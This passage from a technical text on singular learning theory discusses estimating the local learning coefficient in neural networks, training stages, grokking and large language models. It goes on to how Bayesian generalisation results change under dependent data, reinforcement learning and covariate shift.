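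This test has two limitations. First, the researchers chose the sampler settings separately for each size class, and some chains still diverged. Their advice on settings also comes largely from experience with these same linear networks. Second, the formula gives the global λ, but the sampler started from a random optimal parameter, where the local λ could be higher.

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the second difficulty by constructing parameters with different known local values inside one network. They compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate sampler was a version of SGLD that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses a sampler of this kind for agents trained by reward. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural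 Networks* (2026) uses the No-U-Turn Sampler, an older method that needs more computation, for networks that solve differential equations.

The true λ is unknown for nonlinear networks of realistic size, so researchers compare estimates between networks. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, all led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. Training loss could not distinguish most of the runs because it reached zero in them. One would expect this association between λ and accuracy if lower λ meant lower error, but it does not show that λ causes the improvement, because the training settings affect many properties of a network at once.

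### The estimate during training

Chen and colleagues found that the sampled posterior of a small network jumped from a pentagon to a hexagon as data accumulated. They also trained the same network by SGD. The loss stayed level for long periods between sudden drops, and the estimated λ jumped up with each drop. They call the two curves opposing staircases. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, each such transition in training has an underlying transition of the posterior between the same two configurations.

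The hypothesis compares how the posterior changes as n grows with how SGD changes the network during training on a fixed data distribution. The free energy formula also doesn't predict some possible steps. One solution, the 5⁺-gon, resembles the pentagon but gives the ignored input a small positive bias. It has the same λ as the hexagon, 8.5, but a higher loss, 0.0618. To leading order, the posterior gives the hexagon more weight at every n, so only the constant terms could produce a Bayesian transition between these two.

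In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in the training of two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One model had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They estimated λ at many points in training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary between stages wherever it levelled off, before examining what the networks could do.

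For the language model, this gave five stages. In the first, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which, and in the second, it learned common longer phrases. In the third and fourth, it built an induction circuit, a pair of components that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it then. The regression model began by giving the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and later specialised to the kinds of problem in its training data. Runs from other random starting points had similar stages. For the regression model, statistics of the loss's second derivatives did not show the boundaries as clearly.

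The match between stages and abilities is good evidence that the estimate responds to real changes inside a network, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation. In some stages the estimate falls, so training does not simply trade higher λ for lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator throughout training, although λ is defined only at a minimum. They report stable values when the pull towards w* is strong enough, and they describe the link to Bayesian transitions as an analogy.

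### Grokking as a move between basins

In grokking, a network reaches almost perfect training accuracy early, predicts new examples badly for a long time, and then improves abruptly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* proposes that the network first finds a memorising region of low loss and later moves to a generalising region with smaller λ. If the training losses are nearly equal, the posterior gives the second region more weight. The paper treats the timing of the move as a matter of SGD dynamics, since the data set does not grow during training.

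The researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden units, each of which squares its input, on part of the table for addition modulo 53, and repeated the run with 100 random seeds. After training accuracy had levelled off, the estimate of λ (written λ̂), which used only training data, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums increased. The total curvature of the loss, measured by the sum of its second derivatives, also rose and then fell during this transition. Afterwards it rose again while λ̂ continued to fall, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

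The fall supports the proposal, but the paper's exact formulas do not. For a network of width K and modulus p, the memorising solution has λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. The formula for the generalising solution gives K(3p − 1)/2. At the sizes in the experiment, these are

| Solution | λ from the formulas |
|---|---|
| Memorising | between 2,782.5 and 27,136 |
| Generalising | 80,896 |

The exact formulas give the generalising solution a higher λ than the memorising one, the reverse of the proposed order. The two values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. The generalising value would also be smaller if many hidden units were inactive or duplicated others, and would fall below 27,136 with 343 or fewer distinct units. However, the paper finds that the final estimate grows in proportion to the width,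 and takes this as a sign that the extra units are not redundant. Only the sampled estimates therefore support the claim that λ falls during grokking.

The free energy formula allows λ to rise if the loss falls enough, and to fall while the loss stays the same. A lasting rise in λ without any drop in loss would clearly contradict it. In the grokking runs, λ initially rose while training accuracy was nearly constant, so the Bayesian account fits this rise only if training loss fell enough at the same time.

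### Billion-parameter language models

Researchers now run these samplers on much larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* estimated λ for Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and found that the estimates correlate closely with how well the models tolerate compression, such as storing weights with fewer bits. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) sampled weights near those of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. Neither study can compare its estimates with the true λ.

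Ji and colleagues examined what the sampler measures at this scale. They used Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters and 154 saved checkpoints from training. The task was to predict the correct closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They first identified 26 of the model's 144 components as a circuit for this task by disabling components and observing the effect. They then studied the loss around each component separately.

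Under standard settings, the SGLD chains moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. A pull toward the starting weights strong enough to prevent this outweighed the data, so the samples reflected only the prior. The estimate does not describe the local geometry in either case.

Ji and colleagues therefore drew small perturbations and checked that the model's predictions stayed almost the same. Within this region, the loss was very nearly quadratic. For perturbations of about 2.5% of a weight's typical size, the average loss differed from the quadratic approximation by 0.04% in the median case. At stronger settings, where the estimate begins to include steep directions, higher-order terms contributed only 0.032% of its value. In this region, the estimate is a count of directions with substantial curvature, which one can compute from second derivatives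 without sampling.

The count keeps rising with the weight on the data, because more of the weakly curved directions pass the threshold and no gap in the curvatures separates flat directions from steep ones. Over the upper part of the range that Ji and colleagues examined, multiplying the weight by 100 multiplied the estimate by about 16, whereas the definition of λ requires the estimate to approach a constant. This agrees with the objection in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that nearly flat directions determine the posterior at realistic sample sizes. The evidence comes from one model and one artificial task, and the estimate could still approach a constant at far larger sample sizes.

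The estimates still carry some information about function. At the final checkpoint, their ranking of components had a correlation of 0.64 with the effect of disabling each component, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Over training, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect. Replacing the component's own effect with the typical effect across the model gave almost the same figure, 0.50. Much of the association is therefore a trend that all components share.

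Estimates from the chains that moved too far rose with the model's ability to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, while no local quantity followed that ability. An estimate can thus be a useful signal of learning without being an accurate local learning coefficient. The same may be true in smaller transformers, where no one has an exact value to check the estimates against.

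### Does gradient descent sample the posterior?

A Bayesian learner weighs a region by its volume. An optimiser responds to volume only if it explores widely enough to reach larger regions more often, or if it starts in them more often. The a²b² example has no such exploration. SGD has noise from the random choice of batches, but unlike the noise in Langevin sampling, it depends on how much the gradient varies between examples, and it vanishes at a parameter that fits every example exactly. SGD stays at such a parameter once it gets there, whereas a Langevin sampler would keep moving through the whole region around it.

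One reply relies on approximation theorems. The grokking paper cites work by Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei, who approximated SGD with a constant step size by a process that samples a softened posterior. Their analysis assumes that the loss is shaped like a quadratic bowl near the minimum, which is not true of singular models. Levine points to Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. Their derivation shows that the methods are related, but not that the parameters SGD reaches follow the posterior distribution, since small differences in an update rule can accumulate over thousands of steps.

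A more modest reply does not require SGD to sample the posterior. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, treat the neighbourhood of a trained parameter w* as a local Bayesian model and use it to study the network. λ then describes the loss near w*, however w* was found, and researchers can judge an estimate of λ by whether it detects real changes in the network. The studies of training stages provide some support. But this reply does not explain why training reached w*, and the λ/n law no longer predicts the network's error, because that law applies to predictions averaged over a posterior.

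The staircase pattern also has an explanation without a posterior. In a deep linear network, training splits into separate modes, one for each singular value s of the map from inputs to outputs, where s measures the strength of that mode. Levine gives the solution found by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli for two layers that start with small, equal weights. The learned strength a of each mode follows

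τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. With τ = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, a mode with s = 2 is half learned at time 1.9 and one with s = 1 at time 3.5. The loss falls in steps as the network acquires the stronger modes first.

A Bayesian learner would also find the strong modes first. With noise of variance 1 and standardised inputs, learning a mode of strength s reduces the expected log loss on n examples by ns²/2, so for strong modes this reduction outweighs the penalty for a larger λ at smaller n. Because two different mechanisms produce the same order, we cannot tell which one is responsible just by seeing SGD move from simple solutions to complex ones.

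### An open problem at the saddles

Levine proposes connecting the two accounts through deep linear networks, where both have explicit formulas. However, the plateaus are saddles, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. For example, a network with one mode and two weights has loss L = (s − ab)²/2. Training that starts near a = b = 0 lingers there before it learns the mode. If a and b are small and have the same sign, the loss is lower than at the origin. The set of parameters whose loss is less than ε above the saddle's value includes all of these points, so its volume does not shrink to zero with ε. The local learning coefficient is therefore undefined at this saddle.

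The open problem is to find the right replacement for λ at a saddle, calculate it for deep linear networks, and prove or refute that it increases as the loss decreases. Levine suggests one candidate, a two-sided exponent based on the parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's value, above or below.

For the two-weight network, this candidate falls from the saddle to the minimum, when it should rise. Near the origin, the loss differs from the saddle's value by about s|ab|, and the volume where this difference is less than ε shrinks like ε · log(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. At the minimum, where ab = s, the exponent is 1/2. In larger networks, every saddle lies on a surface where the loss equals the saddle's value, and the region around this surface where the loss is within ε of that value has a volume of at least order ε. The exponent at a saddle is therefore never more than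 1, however many modes the network has learned. At the final minimum of a network of width 100 with a full-rank target, λ is 5,000, so a replacement that rises step by step towards that value would have to measure something other than this volume.

Levine also suggests running the existing estimator along the staircase as a first check, because it returns a number at any parameter. In the two-weight example, suppose the pull γ is twice nβs, which is strong enough to hold the sampler near the saddle. To second order, the estimate at the saddle is −1/3, because the downhill direction contributes a negative amount. At the minimum with a = b, it is 1/4. The estimate therefore rises when the network learns the mode, even though the two-sided exponent falls. If the plateaus in larger networks are also near saddles, some of the measured rise in λ̂ may come from the loss of downhill directions rather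 than an increase in complexity.

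## What changes when examples depend on one another

The free energy formula and the λ/n law assume independent examples, but in many data sets the examples depend on one another. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, each word of a text depends on the words before it, and an agent's actions affect what it observes next. How much of the theory still applies depends on whether the data contain independent units and whether the model describes the dependence.

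### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Watanabe's argument for i.i.d. sampling rests on de Finetti's theorem. In the exact form given by *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020), an infinite sequence of examples is exchangeable if and only if there is a random probability distribution q such that, given q, the examples are i.i.d. draws from q.

Suppose someone picks a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are independent given the bias, but dependent for an observer who doesn't know it, since one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3. The proportion of heads converges to the bias of the chosen coin, not to the overall average of 1/2. Watanabe stresses this distinction on the web page *Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Uncertainty*. Similarly, K and λ refer to the particular q that generated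 the data.

The theorem can fail for finite sequences. Suppose someone draws both balls from a bag that holds one red and one black. The two orders are equally likely, but the colours never match, whereas under any mixture of i.i.d. draws they would match at least half the time. Sampling documents without repetition from a finite collection has the same effect, but the effect is negligible when the sample is a small part of the collection.

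In *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, Watanabe argues that it is contradictory to use a prior and a product likelihood while denying that a data-generating distribution q exists. But he accepts that if no such q can be assumed in the real world, measures such as WAIC show only how adequate the model is within the user's own analysis.

Exchangeability fails if the data drift or if a fixed curriculum presents easy problems before hard ones, because early examples then differ systematically from late ones. A product likelihood gives the same final posterior in any order, but halfway through the curriculum the posterior reflects only easy problems, while the remaining ones are hard. Shuffling a training set removes the information in its order, but it does not make future data follow the same distribution. Actions that change later observations also break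 exchangeability. Even a sequence whose distribution never changes over time is not exchangeable if neighbouring examples resemble each other more than distant ones.

### Regression with fixed or dependent inputs

Dependence causes the fewest problems in a regression where the inputs depend on one another but the outputs are independent given the inputs. We can then treat the inputs as fixed, so the noise in the log likelihood is still a sum of independent terms with mean zero, and K becomes an average over the observed inputs.

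WAIC still estimates the loss on new outputs at the same inputs, here called the conditional loss, but leave-one-out cross-validation does not. In the earlier example, the two differed because one input strongly influenced the fit. According to Watanabe, the difference is also large when the inputs have many dimensions.

A linear regression with 50 weights, noise of variance 1 and a flat prior shows the effect of dimension. The inputs are arranged so that every example has the same influence. The table gives the exact average amount by which each quantity exceeds the entropy of the noise.

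| Examples | Conditional loss | WAIC | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.203 | 0.244 | 0.347 |
| 500 | 0.0477 | 0.0517 | 0.0527 |
| 5,000 | 0.00498 | 0.00502 | 0.00503 |

With 100 examples, cross-validation is 71% too high and WAIC is 21% too high. With 5,000, both are within about 1%. Cross-validation therefore fails for fixed inputs only when individual examples still substantially influence the fit.

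A good estimate of the conditional loss can still be misleading if the inputs are strongly dependent. Suppose a machine runs in one of two modes, each with its own weight to learn, and switches mode with probability 0.001 at each step. In the long run it spends half its time in each mode, but there is a 61% chance that 500 consecutive observations all come from one mode. If they do, the conditional excess loss is about 0.001, but the learner has only its prior for the other mode's weight. If that prior is a standard normal, the true weight is 1 and the input is 1, the excess loss in the other mode is 0.35. WAIC does not reflect this larger loss, even though the distribution of the inputs never changed.

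Treating the inputs as fixed does not work when outputs become later inputs. In the time series y_t = w·y_{t−1} + noise, fixing all the inputs also fixes every output except the last, so no independent noise remains in those outputs. Next-token language models have the same structure. For time series, Watanabe mentions leave-future-out cross-validation, which predicts each part of the series using only the data before it.

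### Whole sequences as independent units

If a data set contains many separate sequences, each sequence can count as one example. The model then assigns a probability to the whole sequence, and the dependence inside it is part of that probability.

Hidden Markov models, which engineers have used for speech and DNA, are a standard case. The model moves at random among k hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and each observation depends only on the hidden state at that moment. These models are singular. For example, if two states produce observations in the same way, we cannot tell them apart from the data. *Stochastic complexities of hidden Markov models* (Yamazaki and Watanabe, 2003) uses the algebraic method to find how fast the free energy of such a model grows. *On the likelihood function of HMMs for a long data sequence* (Yamazaki, 2009) distinguishes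 two forms of training data, a large set of sequences and a single very long one. The i.i.d. theory applies directly only to a set of independent sequences.

*An Asymptotic Approximation of the Marginal Likelihood for General Markov Models* (Zwiernik, 2010) calculates learning coefficients for models in which hidden yes-or-no variables form a tree and the observed variables are its leaves. In the smallest case, one hidden variable influences three observed ones, and the model has seven parameters. The learning coefficient λ is 7/2, the regular value, if all three observed variables are correlated with each other, and 2 if they are all uncorrelated. The n in λ log n is the number of independent copies of the whole triple, not the number of individual variables. Zwiernik assumes that the observed proportions fit the model exactly, which leaves out sampling noise.

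For text, this means n is the number of documents. For a model with λ = 100 and 1,000 independent documents of 1,000 tokens each, the penalty λ log n is 691, whereas counting all million tokens would give 1,382. The difference, λ log 1,000, stays constant as more documents of the same length are added, so both counts are consistent with the theorem, which does not specify the constant term. The average excess loss is λ/n = 0.1 per document, or 0.0001 per token.

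This law describes a learner that predicts a whole new document and keeps updating its posterior as it reads. In the earlier regression with duplicated examples, for instance, the second copy in each pair adds no excess loss only because the learner has already updated on the first.

The documents must also be independent of each other, and copied web pages are not. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013), note that WAIC and cross-validation require dividing the data into separate pieces that are ideally conditionally independent. Cross-validation on text should therefore leave out whole documents. The marginal version of WAIC approximates this procedure, as *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* explains for grouped data.

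### Learning from one long sequence

A single long recording contains only one independent unit, so the previous approach gives n = 1. Any guarantee then has to come from mixing, the tendency of a process's later states to become nearly independent of its earlier ones. *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (2008) analyses many independent sequences to avoid complicated mixing conditions, but notes that one long sequence is enough if the sample size is reduced according to the mixing rate. For the machine with two modes, the reduction is a factor of about 1,000 when estimating the share of time spent in each mode, so a million observations are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

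A longer sequence does not guarantee better learning unless there is a known limit on how slowly the process mixes. *Bounds for Learning Lossless Source Coding* (2020), which studies data compression learned from examples, shows that for two-state Markov chains the worst-case loss when learning from one sequence does not fall as the sequence gets longer. For any length, some chain is slow enough to stay in one state throughout. Several sequences help because each has its own starting point. For the two-mode machine, the probability of missing a mode is about 0.1% with ten independent recordings of 50 steps, compared with 61% with one recording of 500 steps.

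Slow mixing does not matter if the model describes the dependence and every step provides information about every parameter. Suppose the only unknown is the machine's switching probability, which is the same in both modes. Whether the machine switches at one step is independent of whether it switches at any other, so learning this probability is the same as learning the bias of a coin. λ is 1/2, and the excess loss eventually falls as 1/(2n), even though the machine rarely switches.

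*How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (Morawski, Després and Rehm, 2025) gives a general result of this kind for regular models. It assumes a stationary, weakly dependent process whose p parameters come from a known prior. The information that the first k observations carry about the future then grows as (p/2) log k, and the excess loss from knowing only k past observations falls as p/(2k). These are the i.i.d. formulas with λ = p/2. The result does not extend to singular models, because the first formula also contains the logarithm of the Fisher matrix's determinant, which is minus infinity in such models.

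For singular hidden Markov models, Gassiat and Rousseau (2014), in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models*, prove that the posterior concentrates when the data are one long sequence and the model may have more states than necessary. They require every transition probability of the true chain to be positive, which makes it forget its starting state exponentially fast. Let D be the distance between the model's density and the true density for a fixed number of consecutive observations, measured as the integral of their absolute difference. With posterior probability approaching 1,

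D · (ρ − 1) < C · √( (log n)/n )

where C is a constant and ρ measures how quickly the model's own chain forgets. For a two-state chain that leaves each state with probability 0.001, ρ − 1 is about 0.002, so the bound on D is 500 times weaker than at ρ − 1 = 1.

The factor ρ − 1 is needed because some models close to the truth may mix poorly even when the true chain mixes well. For example, if the observations are actually independent, a two-state model can match them by giving both states the same output distribution. Its transition probabilities have no effect on the observations, so they can be arbitrarily close to zero. Gassiat and Rousseau remove the factor by choosing a prior that puts little weight on such chains. With two states and one output parameter per state, a Dirichlet prior, the usual choice for a list of probabilities, must have parameters that add up to more than 4 for each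 state, so the uniform prior, with a total of 2, does not qualify. A total of 20 gives a bound on D of order n^(−0.4) · log n. A prior that vanishes exponentially fast near zero improves this to n^(−1/2) · (log n)^(3/2).

These are upper bounds, and they determine neither λ nor the free energy. Watanabe's proof would need changes to supply the missing formula. It relies on sampling noise that stays bounded, but Gassiat and Rousseau recall that when one state is enough, the likelihood advantage of the best two-state model over the one-state model grows without limit. In a second paper, *一本の訓練系列から構成されるHMMの事後分布について* (2009), Yamazaki reports experiments in which the posterior from a single sequence has a distinctive shape, which he explains through the likelihood function. He notes that the algebraic analysis had been established for many sequences but not yet for one.

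The volume law can still give a convergence rate without independence. *Posterior Consistency under dependent errors in non-linear inverse problems* (2026) uses a general theorem, based on one by Ghosal and van der Vaart, that treats the whole data set as a single draw from a joint distribution. Its main condition on the prior is that it must give probability at least exp(−Anε²), for some constant A, to the set of parameters whose joint distribution is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of nε² from the truth, with a similar limit on the variance of the log density ratio. If the joint divergence is roughly nK(w), and the variance is of the same order, the volume law makes this probability about ε^(2λ), so the condition holds when ε² is of order λ(log n)/n. Theorems of this type also require that the data can be used to distinguish distant parameters from the truth. When they apply, λ still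 controls the rate, but the bound has an extra logarithm and does not give the exact constant in the λ/n law.

Results outside Bayesian learning suggest that moderate dependence need not slow learning in neural networks much either. *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data* (2024) proves an error rate of n^(−2p/(2p+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where p is the smoothness of the target and d the number of inputs, which is the standard rate for independent data. The proof requires the dependence between past and future to decay exponentially with the time between them. The result applies to estimators fitted to the data, not to a posterior, and does not involve λ.

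### Data generated by the learner's own policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions according to a policy and receives rewards, so its policy affects its data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to this setting by treating a whole episode, or trajectory, as a single example. Trajectory τᵢ comes from a policy with parameters wᵢ, which may change between episodes. The paper assumes that the trajectories are independent, but they need not be identically distributed.

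The regret G(w), the gap between the best possible expected return and that of policy w, takes the place of K. Estimating it from the episodes of other policies requires weights:

G_n(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ( q_w(τᵢ) / q_{wᵢ}(τᵢ) ) · g(τᵢ)

Here q_w(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under policy w, and g(τ) is the best expected return from τ's starting state minus the return of τ. The environment's unknown probabilities cancel in the ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the actions. The weights make the estimate correct on average, but they can vary widely. Suppose the data come from a policy that turns left half the time, and the candidate policy turns left 90% of the time. An episode of ten left turns then has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, although the average weight is 1.

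The generalised posterior is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nG_n(w)), which treats regret as if it were log loss. The paper proves that the free energy of a small region around an optimal policy w₀ is

F_n = nG_n(w₀) + λ log n + o_P(log n)

where λ is the learning coefficient of the regret and the remainder is small compared with log n. The proof replaces the central limit theorem for identically distributed terms with Lyapunov's version, which allows their distributions to differ. The theorem describes where this posterior concentrates and includes no counterpart to the λ/n law.

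Its main assumption is that no trajectory can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy. A slot machine that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability violates it, because a pull that pays 2 beats the expected return of 1. Under the assumption, an optimal policy has g = 0 in every episode, so there is no noise at the optimum. A version of the relatively finite variance condition must be checked separately for suboptimal policies at local minima of the regret. The predicted jumps from simple to complex policies start at these minima.

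The theorem also takes the parameters w₁, …, wₙ as given. In practice, the learner computes each policy from earlier episodes, so the trajectories are not independent. If the first episode rewards left turns, for example, later policies turn left more often. Lyapunov's theorem does not cover this dependence. A central limit theorem for martingales allows it, and might apply here because each weighted term still has mean G(w) given the past.

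The experiments do include feedback. A network learned to move a mouse to cheese in an 11-by-11 grid of open cells, using gradient steps on expected reward. The mouse first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top-left corner while passing through the cheese where possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. The estimated λ rose sharply whenever the regret dropped, as the theory predicts for the generalised posterior. But during the final phase, the estimate gradually fell in every run while the policy and its regret hardly changed. The paper leaves open how the posterior relates to gradient descent.

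## When test data come from a different distribution

The λ/n law gives the average error on new examples from the training distribution, but people often use a trained model on inputs from a different one. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of animals outdoors may have to recognise animals indoors. Suppose that the n training examples are i.i.d. with input density q_train(x), while the next input comes from a test distribution with density q_test(x).

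*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes several kinds of change. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not the rule q(y|x). Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of different groups in the data. Concept shift changes the rule itself, as when the slope of the earlier line changes from 1 to 2, and a model cannot learn the new rule from the training data alone. Covariate shift is easier to handle because the training examples still provide evidence about the right rule.

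### A free energy with a different last example

Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues (2007), in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different*, analysed the Bayesian learner's error in this setting. For i.i.d. data, the average loss on a new example is the increase in average free energy from n to n + 1 examples. Covariate shift changes only the last example. Let F*_{n+1} be the free energy of n training examples followed by one example whose input comes from the test distribution. Then

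E[test loss after n examples] = E[F*_{n+1}] − E[F_n]

Subtracting the average entropy of the outputs at test inputs gives the test error.

Without a shift, the two terms on the right are values of the same function at n + 1 and n, so its constant cancels and the growth of λ log n determines the difference. With a shift, they are values of two different functions, so their lower-order terms need not cancel. Yamazaki and colleagues describe their important finding as the important role these terms play under a shift, though they can be ignored otherwise.

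The line through the origin shows the effect. Suppose again that the true slope is 1, the prior is a standard normal and every training input is 1 or −1, but the test input is c. Apart from entropy, the two average free energies are exactly

E[F_n]: ½ log(n + 1) = ½ log n + 1/(2n) + …

E[F*_{n+1}]: ½ log(n + 1 + c²) = ½ log n + (1 + c²)/(2n) + …

The difference is about c²/(2n). The ½ log n terms cancel, and the error comes entirely from terms of order 1/n, which are inside the O_p(1) remainder of the free energy formula. With 100 examples, the average error is 0.0049 at c = 1 and 0.0194 at c = 2. So λ and m are not enough to determine the test error, even when n is large.

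Yamazaki and colleagues also propose a variant of stochastic complexity (another name for the free energy) for choosing a model and its hyperparameters under a particular shift. The ordinary free energy is unsuitable because it ranks models by their total loss on training inputs, and the best model for those inputs may do poorly on the test inputs.

### The error of a regular model

For a regular model that contains the truth, we can calculate the leading term. Let I_train be the Fisher information matrix averaged over training inputs, and I_test the same matrix averaged over test inputs. *Asymptotically Constant-Risk Predictive Densities* (2014) starts from a known result:

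average test error ≈ tr( I_train⁻¹ · I_test ) / (2n)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. After n examples, the errors in the estimated parameters have a covariance of about I_train⁻¹/n. A small parameter error δ adds ½ δᵀ I_test δ to the loss on test inputs, and averaging this over δ gives the formula. Without a shift, the product of the matrices is the identity, so its trace is d and the formula reduces to d/(2n).

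Suppose the machine with two modes has a separate weight to learn for each mode, and every input is 1 or −1. During training, the observations are independent, with 99% from mode A and 1% from mode B. At test time, the proportions are reversed. After n training observations, the average error is 1/n on the training distribution and 49.5/n on the test distribution. Almost all of the test error comes from the weight for mode B, because the learner rarely observed that mode.

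In a nonlinear model, the effect of a shift also depends on the true parameter. Consider a logistic regression with one weight β, in which the probability of a positive output is 1/(1 + e^(−βx)). If every training input is 1 and every test input is 2, the test error is 4 times the training-distribution error at β = 0, but only 0.22 times at β = 3, where the outputs at x = 2 are almost certain. *Asymptotically Constant-Risk Predictive Densities* uses this dependence to design a prior for a similar logistic model. As n grows, the prior puts more weight near the parameter with the largest error. This makes the error nearly the same for all parameters and slightly lowers its maximum.

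A mismatch can also help. If a line's test inputs are 1 or −1, training on inputs of 2 or −2 reduces the error from 1/(2n) to 1/(8n), because the slope is easier to estimate from larger inputs. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves a stronger result for Boolean functions, which map strings of bits to yes or no. Some classes of these functions can be learned from a training distribution that differs from the test distribution, but not from the test distribution itself, even with the best learning method for each.

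The trace formula requires the inverse of I_train, which does not exist at a singular parameter. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) used the replica method from statistical physics to derive a formula for the test error of kernel regression, which fits a weighted combination of fixed features. Their formula gives the size of the error when the test distribution shifts, but networks also learn their features, which creates the singularities.

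### A bound from the density ratio

A simple bound covers singular models too. Let D(x) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true output distribution to the learner's prediction at input x, and let r(x) = q_test(x)/q_train(x) be the density ratio. If r(x) is never more than M, then

test error = ∫ q_test(x) D(x) dx = ∫ r(x) q_train(x) D(x) dx ≤ M · G_n

The inequality holds because D(x) is never negative. It applies to every training set and every n, whether or not the learner is Bayesian. Combined with the λ/n law, it limits the average test error to about Mλ/n. For the machine with two modes, M is 99 and λ is 1, so the bound is 99/n, twice the actual error of 49.5/n.

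Yamazaki and colleagues also establish an upper bound on the Bayesian error "under a very general setting". In a follow-up paper, *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift* (2007), Yamazaki and Watanabe report that experiments on singular models support the theoretical findings. They also observe that the basis function, which each unit applies to its input, is important in some cases.

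Two models can have the same error on the training inputs and very different errors elsewhere. A one-unit model a·g(bx) with a true output of zero shows one way this can happen. If g(z) = z, any error in the output is 10 times larger at x = 10 than at x = 1, so the squared error is 100 times larger. If g = tanh and b = 1, the squared error is only 1.7 times larger because tanh levels off.

The density-ratio bound also applies to the distribution of tasks. In in-context learning, a network infers a rule from examples in its input, without changing its weights. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) bounds the error on new tasks by the error on training tasks times the largest ratio between the two task densities. If the training tasks have a heavy-tailed distribution, unusual tasks are more common in training, and this ratio grows more slowly as the test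 task moves away from the typical ones. However, the heavy tail also increases the error on tasks from the training distribution.

The largest ratio, M, is often infinite. If the training inputs are standard normal and the test inputs are normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, M is 3.8. If the test standard deviation is 1 instead, the ratio grows without limit as x increases, so M is infinite and the bound gives no information, even though the two distributions look alike.

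The error can be small even when M is infinite. A line fitted only to inputs of 1 and −1 still predicts well at x = 2, where the training density is zero, because the same slope determines the output everywhere. The density-ratio bound cannot account for this extrapolation because it ignores how the model assumes different inputs are connected.

### Why λ does not show the effect of a shift

Suppose the truth is realisable and the density ratio always lies between two positive constants, c and M. Let K_test be the version of K that averages over test inputs. For each parameter, the divergence at any one input is the same under both distributions, and only the weight on that input changes. Therefore

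c · K(w) ≤ K_test(w) ≤ M · K(w)

If a parameter has K below ε/M, its K_test is below ε, and if its K_test is below ε, its K is below ε/c. The prior volume where K_test is below ε therefore lies between Vol(ε/M) and Vol(ε/c). When ε is small, multiplying it by a constant changes ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) by only a constant factor, so K and K_test have the same λ and m.

In the machine example, λ is 1 whether the machine spends 1% or 99% of its training time in mode B. If it spends 99% of its test time in mode B, the average test error is 49.5/n when mode B made up 1% of training time and 1/n when it made up 99%. Changing the frequencies of the modes within fixed limits does not change the optimal set or the rate at which the volume around it shrinks, but it can change the test error by a large factor.

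The argument needs both the lower and upper limits on r. If some training inputs never occur at test time, r can be zero and only the upper inequality remains, so λ can be lower for the test distribution than for the training distribution. For example, if the machine always runs in mode B at test time, K_test depends on one weight and its λ is 1/2. If r has no upper limit, K_test can be positive at parameters that are optimal for training.

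### Inputs that training does not cover

The earlier two-weight regression, trained only on inputs with x₁ = x₂, is a case of this last kind. The true weights are again (1, 0) and the priors standard normal, but the shared input value now also comes from a standard normal. Under the prior, the sum u = w₁ + w₂ and the difference v = w₁ − w₂ are independent, each with variance 2. The training outputs depend on the weights only through u.

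At the test input (1, −1), the output is v plus noise. Since v keeps its prior distribution, the error there is

½ · ( log 3 + (1 + 1)/3 − 1 ) = 0.383 nats

Apart from entropy, E[F*_{n+1}] exceeds E[F_n] by exactly 0.383 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms) for every n, so here even the constant terms of the two free energies differ. The density ratio is infinite at this input, and unlike the line with one slope, this model does not connect the output there to anything in the training data.

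The error depends on how far the input is from those seen in training. Let s = (x₁ − x₂)/2. Once the learner knows u almost exactly, the error at an input with this s is

½ · ( log(1 + 2s²) − s²/(1 + 2s²) )

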